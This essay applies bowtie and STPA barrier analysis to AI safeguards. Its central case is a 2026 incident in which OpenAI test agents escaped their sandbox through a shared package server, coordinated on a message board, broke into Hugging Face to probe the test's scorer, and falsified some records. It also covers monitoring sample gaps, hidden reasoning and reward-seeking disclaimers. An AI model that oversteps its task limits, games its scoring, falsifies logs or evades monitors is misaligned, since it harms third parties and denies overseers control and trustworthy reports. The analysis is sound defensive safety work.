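For AI safeguards, the larger problem is likely to be failures that routine tests don't detect. Testing a shutdown valve may interrupt production, but a company can send a classifier a dummy request every hour at almost no cost. This would quickly reveal that someone had switched the classifier off, but not that it misses a kind of jailbreak nobody thought to include in the test.

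### Why a constant failure rate is doubtful for AI

The formula also assumes a constant failure rate. That is reasonable for valves, since those of the same type tend to fail in similar ways from year to year. It is less reasonable for AI safeguards, because people look for jailbreaks and share what they find. A safeguard can hold for months and then fail for thousands of users on the day someone publishes a method.

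Suppose a barrier's failure rate starts at 0.02 a month and doubles every three months as attackers improve. If a company tests and repairs the barrier every six months, the average probability of failure is about 0.09 in the first half-year and about 0.30 in the second. If the company assumed the rate had stayed at 0.02, it would report 0.06 for both periods.

Attackers can also choose when to strike, so a safeguard's average probability of failure over time can understate the risk they pose. The average is a fair estimate for a petrol tank because the timing of large deliveries doesn't depend on whether the trip is broken. But someone who wants help with a weapon can try every day until the safeguard is down. Even with an average of 0.01, that person could succeed after a few months.

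Better models also raise the harm from each failure. A classifier that misses 5% of dangerous requests can keep the same miss rate while the answers it lets through become much more useful. The formula is still useful for accidental faults, such as a setting that someone forgot to restore. For deliberate attacks, remeasuring the failure rate after each new model or published jailbreak would be safer than reusing an old one.

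### Seven ways AI safeguards degrade

The table below lists ways a company could track seven degradation factors. The company needs to set a limit for each indicator in advance, so that crossing the limit leads to the action without a new debate.

| Degradation factor | Indicator | Action when it crosses the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Share of a standard set of dangerous requests that succeeds, before and after the update | Hold back the update until the safeguards match the old result |
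| New tools | Number of tools and permissions that agents have but nobody has tested with the current safeguards | Withdraw the tool until someone tests it |
| Growing capability | Rise in dangerous-capability scores since the last full test of the safeguards | Restrict access and retest |
| Safeguards switched off for a test | Hours since the switch-off, and whether someone has checked that the test environment is sealed | End the test and restore the safeguards |
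| Uncovered traffic | Share of traffic checked on each route, and the result of a dummy request sent along it | Close the route or extend the safeguard to it |
| Unanswered alerts | Age of the oldest open alert, and share of dismissed alerts that a second reviewer reopens | Pause the activity and assign more reviewers |
| Exemptions | Number of exempt users, their traffic, and days since anyone last approved the exemption | Cancel the exemption unless a named person renews it |

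Most of the public evidence on these factors comes from Anthropic. Constantin noted in August 2026 that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The many lapses below therefore partly reflect Anthropic's openness, and they don't show that its safeguards are in worse condition than other companies'.

### New models and new tools

A new model can weaken a safeguard even if it is better overall. In its automated behaviour audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to believe claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, but less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. A single score would average these changes, so a company that relies on the model to reject false claims of authority needs the separate result to see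 that this barrier weakened.

Tests can also become less informative over time. Constantin reported that Anthropic's clearest evaluations of automated research had reached their ceiling and could no longer measure improvements. Some evaluations had also leaked into training data, which makes a good result less informative because the model may have already seen the questions. In the colour scheme, a safeguard that depends on such a test should move from green towards white, even if the latest score is excellent.

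Agents' tools and permissions can change without anyone deciding to change them. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks turned off. Neither logging nor automated monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. One of the agents deleted many other computing jobs, and people discovered the problem because the jobs were gone.

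Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. An inventory of agents running without checks would have shown the danger before the deletion, if someone had been responsible for reading it.

### Exemptions and switched-off safeguards

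Anthropic's contractors used its models without biological classifiers for 11 months because of an exemption setting intended only for internal use. The classifiers had never worked on this route, even when Anthropic first deployed them in May 2025, so the failure wasn't a case of degradation. A dummy request through the contractors' platform on the first day would probably have exposed the gap, and monthly requests would have limited it to about a month.

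According to Constantin, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report hadn't considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. This matches the first degradation factor for the tank's trip, where nobody realises that a barrier is needed. A bowtie with a line for contractors should have shown the classifiers in black, or in white if the person colouring it didn't know about the setting.

Anthropic later searched every message that people had sent during the period and flagged 1,197 conversations. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 from other sources. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic raised its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", and said that the discovery made other unknown gaps of this kind more likely. This response was sensible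 because, although the search was reassuring about the past, the length of time the gap had lasted was evidence about how well the company checks its safeguards.

If a company publishes only its response time, readers cannot tell how long a safeguard was down. In a separate lapse on the same platforms, contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key for models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which had no blocking biological classifiers on those platforms. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but Mythos Preview had by then been reachable for about two weeks.

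Testing can require a company to switch safeguards off, as it did for the evaluations behind the July 2026 incidents. The remaining barriers then need closer checks than usual. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. It paused cybersecurity evaluations and resumed them after moving high-risk ones to stronger sandboxes and building a classifier that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person.

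Anthropic now wants testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. It also wants them to have the model look for a way out beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. It has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. Checking before each run suits a sandbox better than a monthly test, because one wrong setting can unseal it between runs.

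The earliest of Anthropic's evaluation incidents took place in April and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter to the company published by US Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Without that disclosure, the incident might have gone unnoticed for longer, since no scheduled check had found it.

### How much traffic the monitors read

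Anthropic publishes how much of its internal AI use automated monitors check afterward. The table lists four of these sampling rates, with the chance that the monitor checks at least one of several bad actions if it samples each action independently.

| Internal traffic | Share checked | At least one of 10 bad actions | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially impactful actions by common coding agents | 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
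| Certain other tool use where the model reasons at length | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Other traffic involving tools | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.2% | 2% |

Another monitor reads all of the long reasoning and answers from the most common agent software, for most internal users. Sampling works well against an agent that misbehaves often, but if a monitor reads only 0.2% of actions, an agent could take 100 bad ones and still have an 82% chance that the monitor reads none of them. A single coverage figure for the whole company would hide the difference between sampling and reading everything.

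Reading a bad action also doesn't guarantee catching it. A second stage removes false alarms before people see the results, cutting them by a factor of about 185, according to thezvi. In two of the cases tested, it also discarded most of the real problems. If it dropped half of the real problems, the chance of catching at least one of ten bad actions at a 25% sampling rate would fall from 94% to 74%. After this stage, researchers review about 50 cases a week by hand.

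Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring coverage has gaps and that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of them. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended the monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its most advanced models. If it published the same figures again in each Risk Report, outsiders could see whether coverage keeps up with the growth in use.

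### Alerts that people dismissed

A monitor can work well even when the barrier it belongs to has degraded. For example, Anthropic uses automated reviews to find faulty training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward. If a task rewards cheating, the model may learn to cheat elsewhere, so these reviews help maintain the model's own good behaviour. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training for longer.

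By spring 2026, the company was also creating tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and required every repaired task to pass it before returning to training. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use because they rewarded cheating, had wrong settings, didn't work or had other problems.

The number of open alerts wouldn't have revealed the wrong dismissals, because dismissed alerts aren't counted as open. A company can find wrong dismissals by having a second person recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts. If that person reopens 10 out of 100, about 10% of the remaining dismissed alerts are probably real problems too. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing an alert.

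It has also acted on early signs that a model was getting worse. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. Going back to an earlier version removed the behaviour before release.

### How often companies have to look again

The reporting intervals AI companies promise are long by the standards of an oil platform. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Risk Report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may be six months away. A reader could therefore rely on information that is seven months old. Thezvi remarked that a one-month delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now felt like quite a while.

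Other promises depend on events, which suits safeguards that change with each model. Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish one. It also promises to keep its safeguards as described in its latest report or to record noteworthy departures, usually in the next report. So a safeguard could be off for months before the public learned of it, although staff might know immediately.

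An outside organisation reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year. It checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were good. The reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time and described the classifiers, even if an entire route had no classifiers.

The intervals between evaluations can also lengthen. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations only three days after its three-month limit, and then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. Doubling the interval doubles the average time a new dangerous ability could go unnoticed, from about six weeks to three months if it is equally likely to appear at any time. A better test might justify that delay when models improve slowly, but less so as they improve faster.

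### When models stop showing their reasoning

Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. They may catch a plan to cheat before any harm occurs, but only if the model writes the plan down. In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and researchers at OpenAI both reported findings that make visible reasoning a weaker basis for monitoring, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

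Training can also make a model's reasoning a less reliable source of information. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise a model for what its reasoning says, because the model might learn to hide its real reasons. But it found that it had done so accidentally in a fraction of its training runs because of wrong settings, and it has added technical measures to make this less likely.

This kind of degradation is hard to notice because the monitoring software still runs, the coverage figure stays the same, and the number of alerts may even fall. To detect it, a company could plant known bad actions in test runs and compare how many the monitor catches with the model's written reasoning and how many it catches from the actions alone. If it catches 90% with the reasoning and 60% without, the reasoning adds 30 percentage points. If the first figure drops to 65% with a new model, most of that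 benefit is gone, and the barrier should turn yellow until the company restricts what the model may do or finds another way to catch the missed cases.

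## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, barrier by barrier

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the actions of the agents and the staff, often to the minute, and has enough detail for an outsider to draw the bowtie and check which barriers were in place.

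The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They also began leaving each other messages on a shared server, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

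### Placing the controls on a bowtie

Suppose the top event is "an AI agent under evaluation gains unauthorised access to outside systems". The threat is an agent that can't solve its task and looks for help elsewhere. The table sorts the controls by the rules of CCPS and EI, though OpenAI's report doesn't sort them this way.

| Control | Position on the bowtie | Condition in July |
|---|---|---|
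| Isolated container for each run | Prevention barrier | Bypassed on 8 July, broken on 9 July |
| Block on direct internet access | Prevention barrier | Working, but agents went around it |
| Package server, which supplies agents with software | Part of the internet block | Rebuilt on 6 July, with flaws nobody knew about |
| Security monitoring and on-call staff who can stop a run | Prevention barrier before the top event, mitigation barrier after it | Running, and led to a pause after the outage of 4 July, but missed the attacks of 8–13 July |
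| The model's own restraint | Prevention barrier | Weakened |
| Classifiers that block hacking | Prevention barrier | Off by design |
| Production system prompt and surrounding software | Degradation control for the model's restraint | Off by design |
| Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions | Prevention barrier | Off by design |
| Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | Detection step of a barrier | Not running on these tests |
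| Hugging Face's own detection and response | Mitigation barrier | Worked, after about two days |

With this wording, the top event happened before the attack on Hugging Face. At 08:30 UTC on 9 July, agents took control of a customer's application running at Modal, a cloud computing company. They first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers 44 hours later.

The words "under evaluation" also affect how controls are classified. On 13 May, an agent in training had already tried to find a missing file by using someone else's Hugging Face login, which was exposed on the internet. On 26 May, other agents used exposed logins to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence linking the 26 May activity to the July intrusion. But if the analyst had written "in training or evaluation", the top event would have come eight weeks earlier, and everything OpenAI did in June would count as mitigation.

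### Eight weeks of warnings

Detecting, deciding and acting failed at different points in the sequence.

| Date | What happened | What failed at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | Decide |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | Decide |
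| 4–6 July | Agent activity crashes the package server, a new alert follows, and staff pause some evaluations and repair the server | Detect (late) and decide (too narrowly) |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume | Decide |
| 8–10 July | Agents reach the internet again and take over the application at Modal | Detect |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face, which cuts them off | Detect |
| 19 July | An alert leads staff to start stopping the runs | Decide and act (too slowly) |
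| From 20 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents and contains the agents | Nothing, but the harm was done |

The monitoring tool worked as intended on 27 June. Staff traced its alert to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the package server both to exchange messages and as a route through the network. The agents had taken administrator control of that server the day before. OpenAI doesn't explain why the staff thought the run could continue. They may have seen signs of hacking as normal in a test of hacking ability.

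Two groups of people had now seen the message board, but the leaders who handled the outage a week later didn't know about it or understand its significance. They treated the problem as a compromised server. Staff took the server offline, cancelled the agents' logins, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. The rebuild also wiped the message board as a side effect.

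These were real repairs, and three attempts to reach the internet through the new server failed on 6 July. But the agents could still reach a server with internet access, and they found another way through by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart.

OpenAI then missed the whole attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

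The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, which the agents were by then attacking too. It came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Under OpenAI's later 30-minute rule, the runs would have stopped about two hours before the agents read those secrets.

OpenAI staff made the connection to Hugging Face by accident. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some logins it had found during its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI had removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. It stopped all use and training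 of the research model on 25 July.

### One server behind several controls

The package server was there for safety as well as convenience. Agents often need to install software, and the internal server let them do so without contacting public sites directly. The server itself had internet access so that it could download packages.

The package server was a common cause of failure for three kinds of isolation. An agent that could misuse it could reach the internet without breaking the block on direct access, and could leave messages for agents that were supposed to work alone. An agent that controlled the server could also use it to start attacks on OpenAI's other systems. On 9 July the internet block worked as designed and stopped an agent that had already broken out of its container. The agent then got out through the package server.

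Many runs also used the same login for the server. Agents turned that ordinary login into administrator access in June, so one weakness put every run with the login at risk. Removing it in July was a good repair but left the shared server in place.

Detection depended on some of the same systems. The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used them to interfere with the tool, but intruders who can read a monitor's credentials may be able to stop it from detecting them. A dependency table with a row for "where its secrets are stored" would have listed the package server and the monitoring tool together.

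The agents weren't independent of each other either. Most were copies of one model, and they saved their discoveries where later copies could find them. A barrier that would stop 99 out of 100 agents working alone gives much less protection if the hundredth can tell the others how it got through.

### Safeguards that were off

OpenAI ran the test without its production classifiers because they would have blocked the hacking that the test was supposed to measure. That is a good reason to turn off the classifiers for the assigned target, but a weaker reason to leave out auto-review of actions aimed at other systems. It does not justify leaving out monitoring, which can be done without making the agent worse at its task.

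OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company already monitored the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but didn't run these monitors on the evaluations involved in the incident. A bowtie diagram would show the classifiers in black because they were switched off, and the reasoning monitors in red because OpenAI hadn't put them on this path.

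After the incident, OpenAI measured how much some of the missing safeguards would have helped. It built a new test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get, this behaviour could fall more than a hundredfold. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

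These results are encouraging but preliminary. OpenAI doesn't publish the underlying rates or the number of runs, and "can drop" may describe the best case. It also says in one place that the production software is ChatGPT's and in another that it belongs to Codex, its coding product.

Making each agent a hundred times less likely to attack can also reduce the chance of an incident by much less than a hundredfold. Suppose OpenAI launches 10,000 agents, and each independently has a 1% chance of attacking an outside system. About 100 will attack. If the chance falls to 0.01%, the expected number falls to one, but the chance that at least one agent attacks is still 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent that attacks could then share its method with the rest.

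OpenAI also calculates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That alert might still have come too late to prevent the top event, which happened 44 hours before the breach. OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so their success on it is weaker evidence of how they would do on a new one.

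### The mitigation that Hugging Face carried out

Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI models sorted through the company's security records and picked out a pattern that revealed the intrusion. The company then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, and replaced the stolen credentials. It also got Modal to shut the agents out of the customer's application there.

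By then the agents had run their own commands on 41 production servers, taken full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets. Its mitigation barrier was therefore partly effective, which is enough to count.

It may also have been slow. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerting, among other improvements, so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

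Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests for containing real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events. A filter that acts as a prevention barrier against one hacker can thus weaken a mitigation barrier against another.

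An assessment of OpenAI's safeguards shouldn't give OpenAI credit for Hugging Face's response. OpenAI didn't design or test that barrier, and the next victim might not have one.

### OpenAI's lesson about independence

OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls across threat prevention, detection, and mitigation". It added that companies should expect models to attack the controls themselves and should have further controls against such attacks. Process engineers have long required something similar, although OpenAI lists detection as a separate function. The 27 June alert did not prevent anything, although it was independent enough of the agents to work.

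Agents that can save their progress can get around independent controls one at a time, so OpenAI is too optimistic when it argues that such controls force a group of agents to get around all of them simultaneously. In April the agents first wrote a file to the server, in May they used the server to exchange messages and reach the internet, and in June they took control of it. A company has to notice and repair the first failure before the agents reach the second control.

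The later changes address all three elements of a barrier, and the isolation as well:

- For isolation, OpenAI removed the package server from this research environment. High-risk code now has to run in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network control.
- For detection, it is adding sensors, tripwires and automatic checks that the controls still work, along with much wider monitoring of reasoning.
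- For decisions, it is defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a run, and who can approve a restart.
- For action, it is building a tool that can halt every evaluation of a given type, and another that ends a run if nobody answers the alert.

The changes to decisions matter most for this incident, since decisions failed in May, in June and before the restart. They are also the hardest to check from outside. In August OpenAI described several of the changes, including automatic shutdown, as still in development, so a bowtie drawn that month should not have counted those changes as fully in place.

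OpenAI now also trains its models by rewarding them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should mean that fewer agents try to get out, but it doesn't add a barrier against those that still do.

### What the outside investigators found

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, at the company's invitation, studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

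The agents could already produce the answers to their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed.

The model's own restraint stopped only a minority of agents. Several wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, often after recognising that it was outside their task. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. OpenAI's instructions allowed the agents to exploit only the specified weakness in the assigned software.

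METR also found that something other than a known barrier may have limited the damage. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know, so an analyst can't credit the stop to any particular barrier. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July.

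The two reports appear to conflict on whether agents altered their own records. OpenAI found no attempt that changed the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied, in which agents had falsified some recorded actions or results. These falsifications were small and obvious tests. The two organisations may also be describing different logs. The conflict matters because a monitor that relies on a record the agent can change isn't independent of the threat.

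METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's repairs, or anything after 13 July. It therefore doesn't confirm OpenAI's account of why the barriers failed or establish whether the new ones will hold. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions without a note in the text. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

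Journalists criticised different parts of the barrier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, called the monitoring inadequate and said that OpenAI didn't know about the breach for a week. That criticism fits the period from 8 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused more on warnings that people saw but didn't act on, which fits May and June better. Forlini also noted that OpenAI hadn't published the exact prompt. Without it, outsiders can't judge how clearly the company had told the agents where to stop.

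Others asked who can make a company disclose such things. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the breach.

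### What a count would have shown on 7 July

OpenAI could have listed nine of its own controls on the day the evaluations resumed. In its first disclosure two weeks later, OpenAI (2026) still called the test environment "highly isolated". A reader who saw only the list and that description would have had little reason to worry.

Sorting the nine controls by function leaves at most three barriers. Three controls were off by design and a fourth wasn't running on these tests, which leaves five. The package server was part of the internet block, so there were at most four complete barriers. The container and the internet block could both fail through that server, so under the independence rule they count as one barrier, isolation. The other two are the monitoring with its on-call staff and the model's own restraint.

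None of the three barriers was in good condition. The isolation had just failed seriously and been quickly repaired. Ten days earlier, the on-call staff had let a compromised run continue. Agents from the same research programme had been ignoring their limits since May.

Much of this was knowable at the time. OpenAI had chosen which safeguards to turn off, its engineers knew that every container relied on the package server, and staff had found the compromise on 5 July. Reviewers who met and asked CCPS and EI's questions about the condition of the barriers, and whether it was safe to continue, would have had good grounds to delay the restart. But they would also have needed the observations from May and June, which a diagram would show only if someone had added them.

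Other parts of the analysis are easier in hindsight. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, so an auditor might have marked it green after the repair. Even the software's maker did not know about the flaws the agents used next. An analyst would probably have drawn the threat as one agent working alone, because OpenAI had designed the runs to be separate. Few people would have predicted hundreds of agents dividing up the work.

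The decision of 27 June is also hard to judge because OpenAI doesn't say how many other alerts the staff received. If hacking tests set off 200 alerts a month and only one mattered, stopping for each would have interrupted the tests almost seven times a day. Even the choice of top event relies on hindsight, since an analyst worried about the theft of OpenAI's models might have drawn a careful diagram with no line leading to Hugging Face.

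The diagram could also have gone out of date while the model was still in training. OpenAI later found that during one of the training runs behind the research model, agents had probed systems outside their tasks more and more often, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. The same barriers faced more frequent attempts from more practiced agents. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

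## Does barrier analysis suit AI systems?

A more imaginative team might have drawn a better bowtie diagram before the July attack. But some safety engineers and AI researchers think the method itself, which was developed for tanks and pipes, misses or distorts much of what can go wrong with AI.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Bowtie diagrams represent an accident as a chain of failures that a barrier could have interrupted. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that this view is too narrow for systems that depend on software. Software usually contributes to an accident by doing what its developers intended in circumstances where that is unsafe, rather than by breaking the way a valve does.

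Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators restarting a reactor warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. It did, and the resulting gas raised the pressure. Meanwhile, liquid had risen too high in a connected vessel. An automatic device closed the line to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep the liquid out, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded, although none of the physical protections had failed until then.

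This accident is awkward to draw because a bowtie diagram puts each threat on its own line. The automatic device is a good barrier on the line for liquid entering the flare, but it disables a barrier on the line for excess pressure. The usual independence test wouldn't reveal the problem because it checks whether one fault could defeat two barriers, and this accident involved no fault. Something similar happened after the attack on Hugging Face, when the safety filters of commercial models worked as intended and blocked the company's own investigation.

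Other engineers share part of this concern. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers traditionally assumed a system was safe if it worked as intended, but a recent standard for road vehicles requires carmakers to check that assumption.

### How STPA works

Leveson's method for finding such problems is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a question of control. A controller is a person, team or program that gives instructions to something else, receives feedback about it, and has a "process model", or picture of what is going on. At Moerdijk, nobody had given the operators information about how fast the reactor's temperature was rising. They thought it was warming too slowly and added heat.

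Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent can edit code and browse the web, but nobody knows whether it is trustworthy, so a weaker AI and human auditors check its work. The setting comes from a sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) by Korbak and colleagues. The analysis has four steps:

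1. Name the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius concentrated on the loss of intellectual property, and on the hazard that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint: the agent must not send such data.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what can instruct whom, and what feedback comes back. Here it includes the developers who can shut the agent down, the monitors, the auditors and the software that passes work between them.
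3. Examine each instruction for ways it could be unsafe. Harm might follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it in force for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out why each unsafe instruction might occur, or why a correct one might have no effect. The results are called loss scenarios.

Mylius developed four scenarios in detail. The last column of the table shows where each could go on a bowtie.

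| What goes wrong | Why it might happen | Place on a bowtie |
|---|---|---|
| Staff shut the agent down too late | They want to finish important research, and security staff lack the authority to insist | Degradation factor for the shutdown barrier |
| The agent keeps its memory after a reset | The reset has a bug, and nothing checks that it worked | Degradation factor for the monitors, because the agent can plan around them |
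| An auditor approves malicious work | The agent has persuaded the auditor, and nobody checks the decision | Degradation factor for the human audit |
| The agent saves notes to itself in ordinary files | Code review doesn't notice a pattern of small changes | Degradation factor for the monitors, as with the failed reset |

Mylius concluded that addressing such causes would strengthen the safety case. AI companies could easily miss them, because their frameworks mention workshops, expert discussions and forecasts but describe no systematic way of searching for hazards.

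Mylius's scenarios look more plausible after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left messages on a shared server and staff let a compromised run continue. The match isn't exact, because Mylius imagined an agent writing notes to itself, and OpenAI hasn't explained why staff let the run go on.

The study can't show that STPA works better than a bowtie, because nobody drew a bowtie of the same system. Mylius also acknowledges that Korbak and colleagues never meant their sketch to be exhaustive, and that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

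Leveson describes a more direct test, although it compared STPA with a different method. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team asks how each flow, pressure or temperature could depart from what the designers intended. An experienced team did this for part of a fertiliser plant and recommended 436 actions. After the plant opened, a missing valve function that the team hadn't identified contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire then studied the same design information and found the problem, with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

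This is encouraging, but it comes from one plant, and Leveson, who reported it, developed STPA. She acknowledges that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

### Using STPA and bowties together

Since all four of Mylius's scenarios fit on a bowtie, a company could use STPA to look for dangers and a bowtie to track the barriers against them. In the persuaded-auditor scenario, the bowtie would show the human audit as a barrier, persuasion as a degradation factor, and a second reviewer or regular rotation of auditors as degradation controls. Someone could then check each month whether auditors were still being rotated.

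The two methods also define a complete control in much the same way. STPA's feedback, process model and instruction correspond closely to detecting, deciding and acting. A monitor whose alerts reach nobody would appear in an STPA diagram as feedback with no controller to use it, and neither an STPA analyst nor a bowtie analyst would have reason to call it prevention.

Leveson presents the new approach as an extension of the old one, and it still covers component failures. In *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024), Slater and Hill instead propose extending the bowtie itself to represent systems that don't behave like a simple chain.

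Some findings will still fit badly in a barrier diagram. When a barrier on one line disables a barrier on another, as at Moerdijk, the problem is easier to see in a diagram of the whole control structure, so a company would need to keep both diagrams and update them together. The extra work may be manageable. Mylius cites a trial of STPA at Google that took two engineers five months of part-time work and would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done it at the outset.

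Leveson's objection is a good reason not to rely on bowties alone to discover hazards. It is also a reason not to multiply barriers' failure rates together, since a barrier can work perfectly and still contribute to an accident. But it gives little reason to stop sorting controls by function.

### Attackers and models that adapt

An attacker can study a classifier to find a way past it, and a capable model may be able to work out what its monitors will notice, so a failure rate from last month's tests may not describe the next attempt. This problem doesn't arise with the high-level trip that stops a petrol tank from overfilling, because petrol can't adapt to the trip.

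Suppose a classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests in English and 20% of those in a rarer language, and 95% of the test requests are in English. Its average miss rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. An attacker who discovers the difference will use the rarer language and succeed 20% of the time, about ten times the average rate. Halving the misses in English would lower the average but wouldn't hinder this attacker.

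Byrnes distinguishes reliability from robustness in a discussion below *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026). A car might work 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but hardly ever at high speed in cold rain. Byrnes accepts that developers could make a language model equally reliable at a specific task in a specific setting. But despite years of work, nobody has made one that users can't jailbreak.

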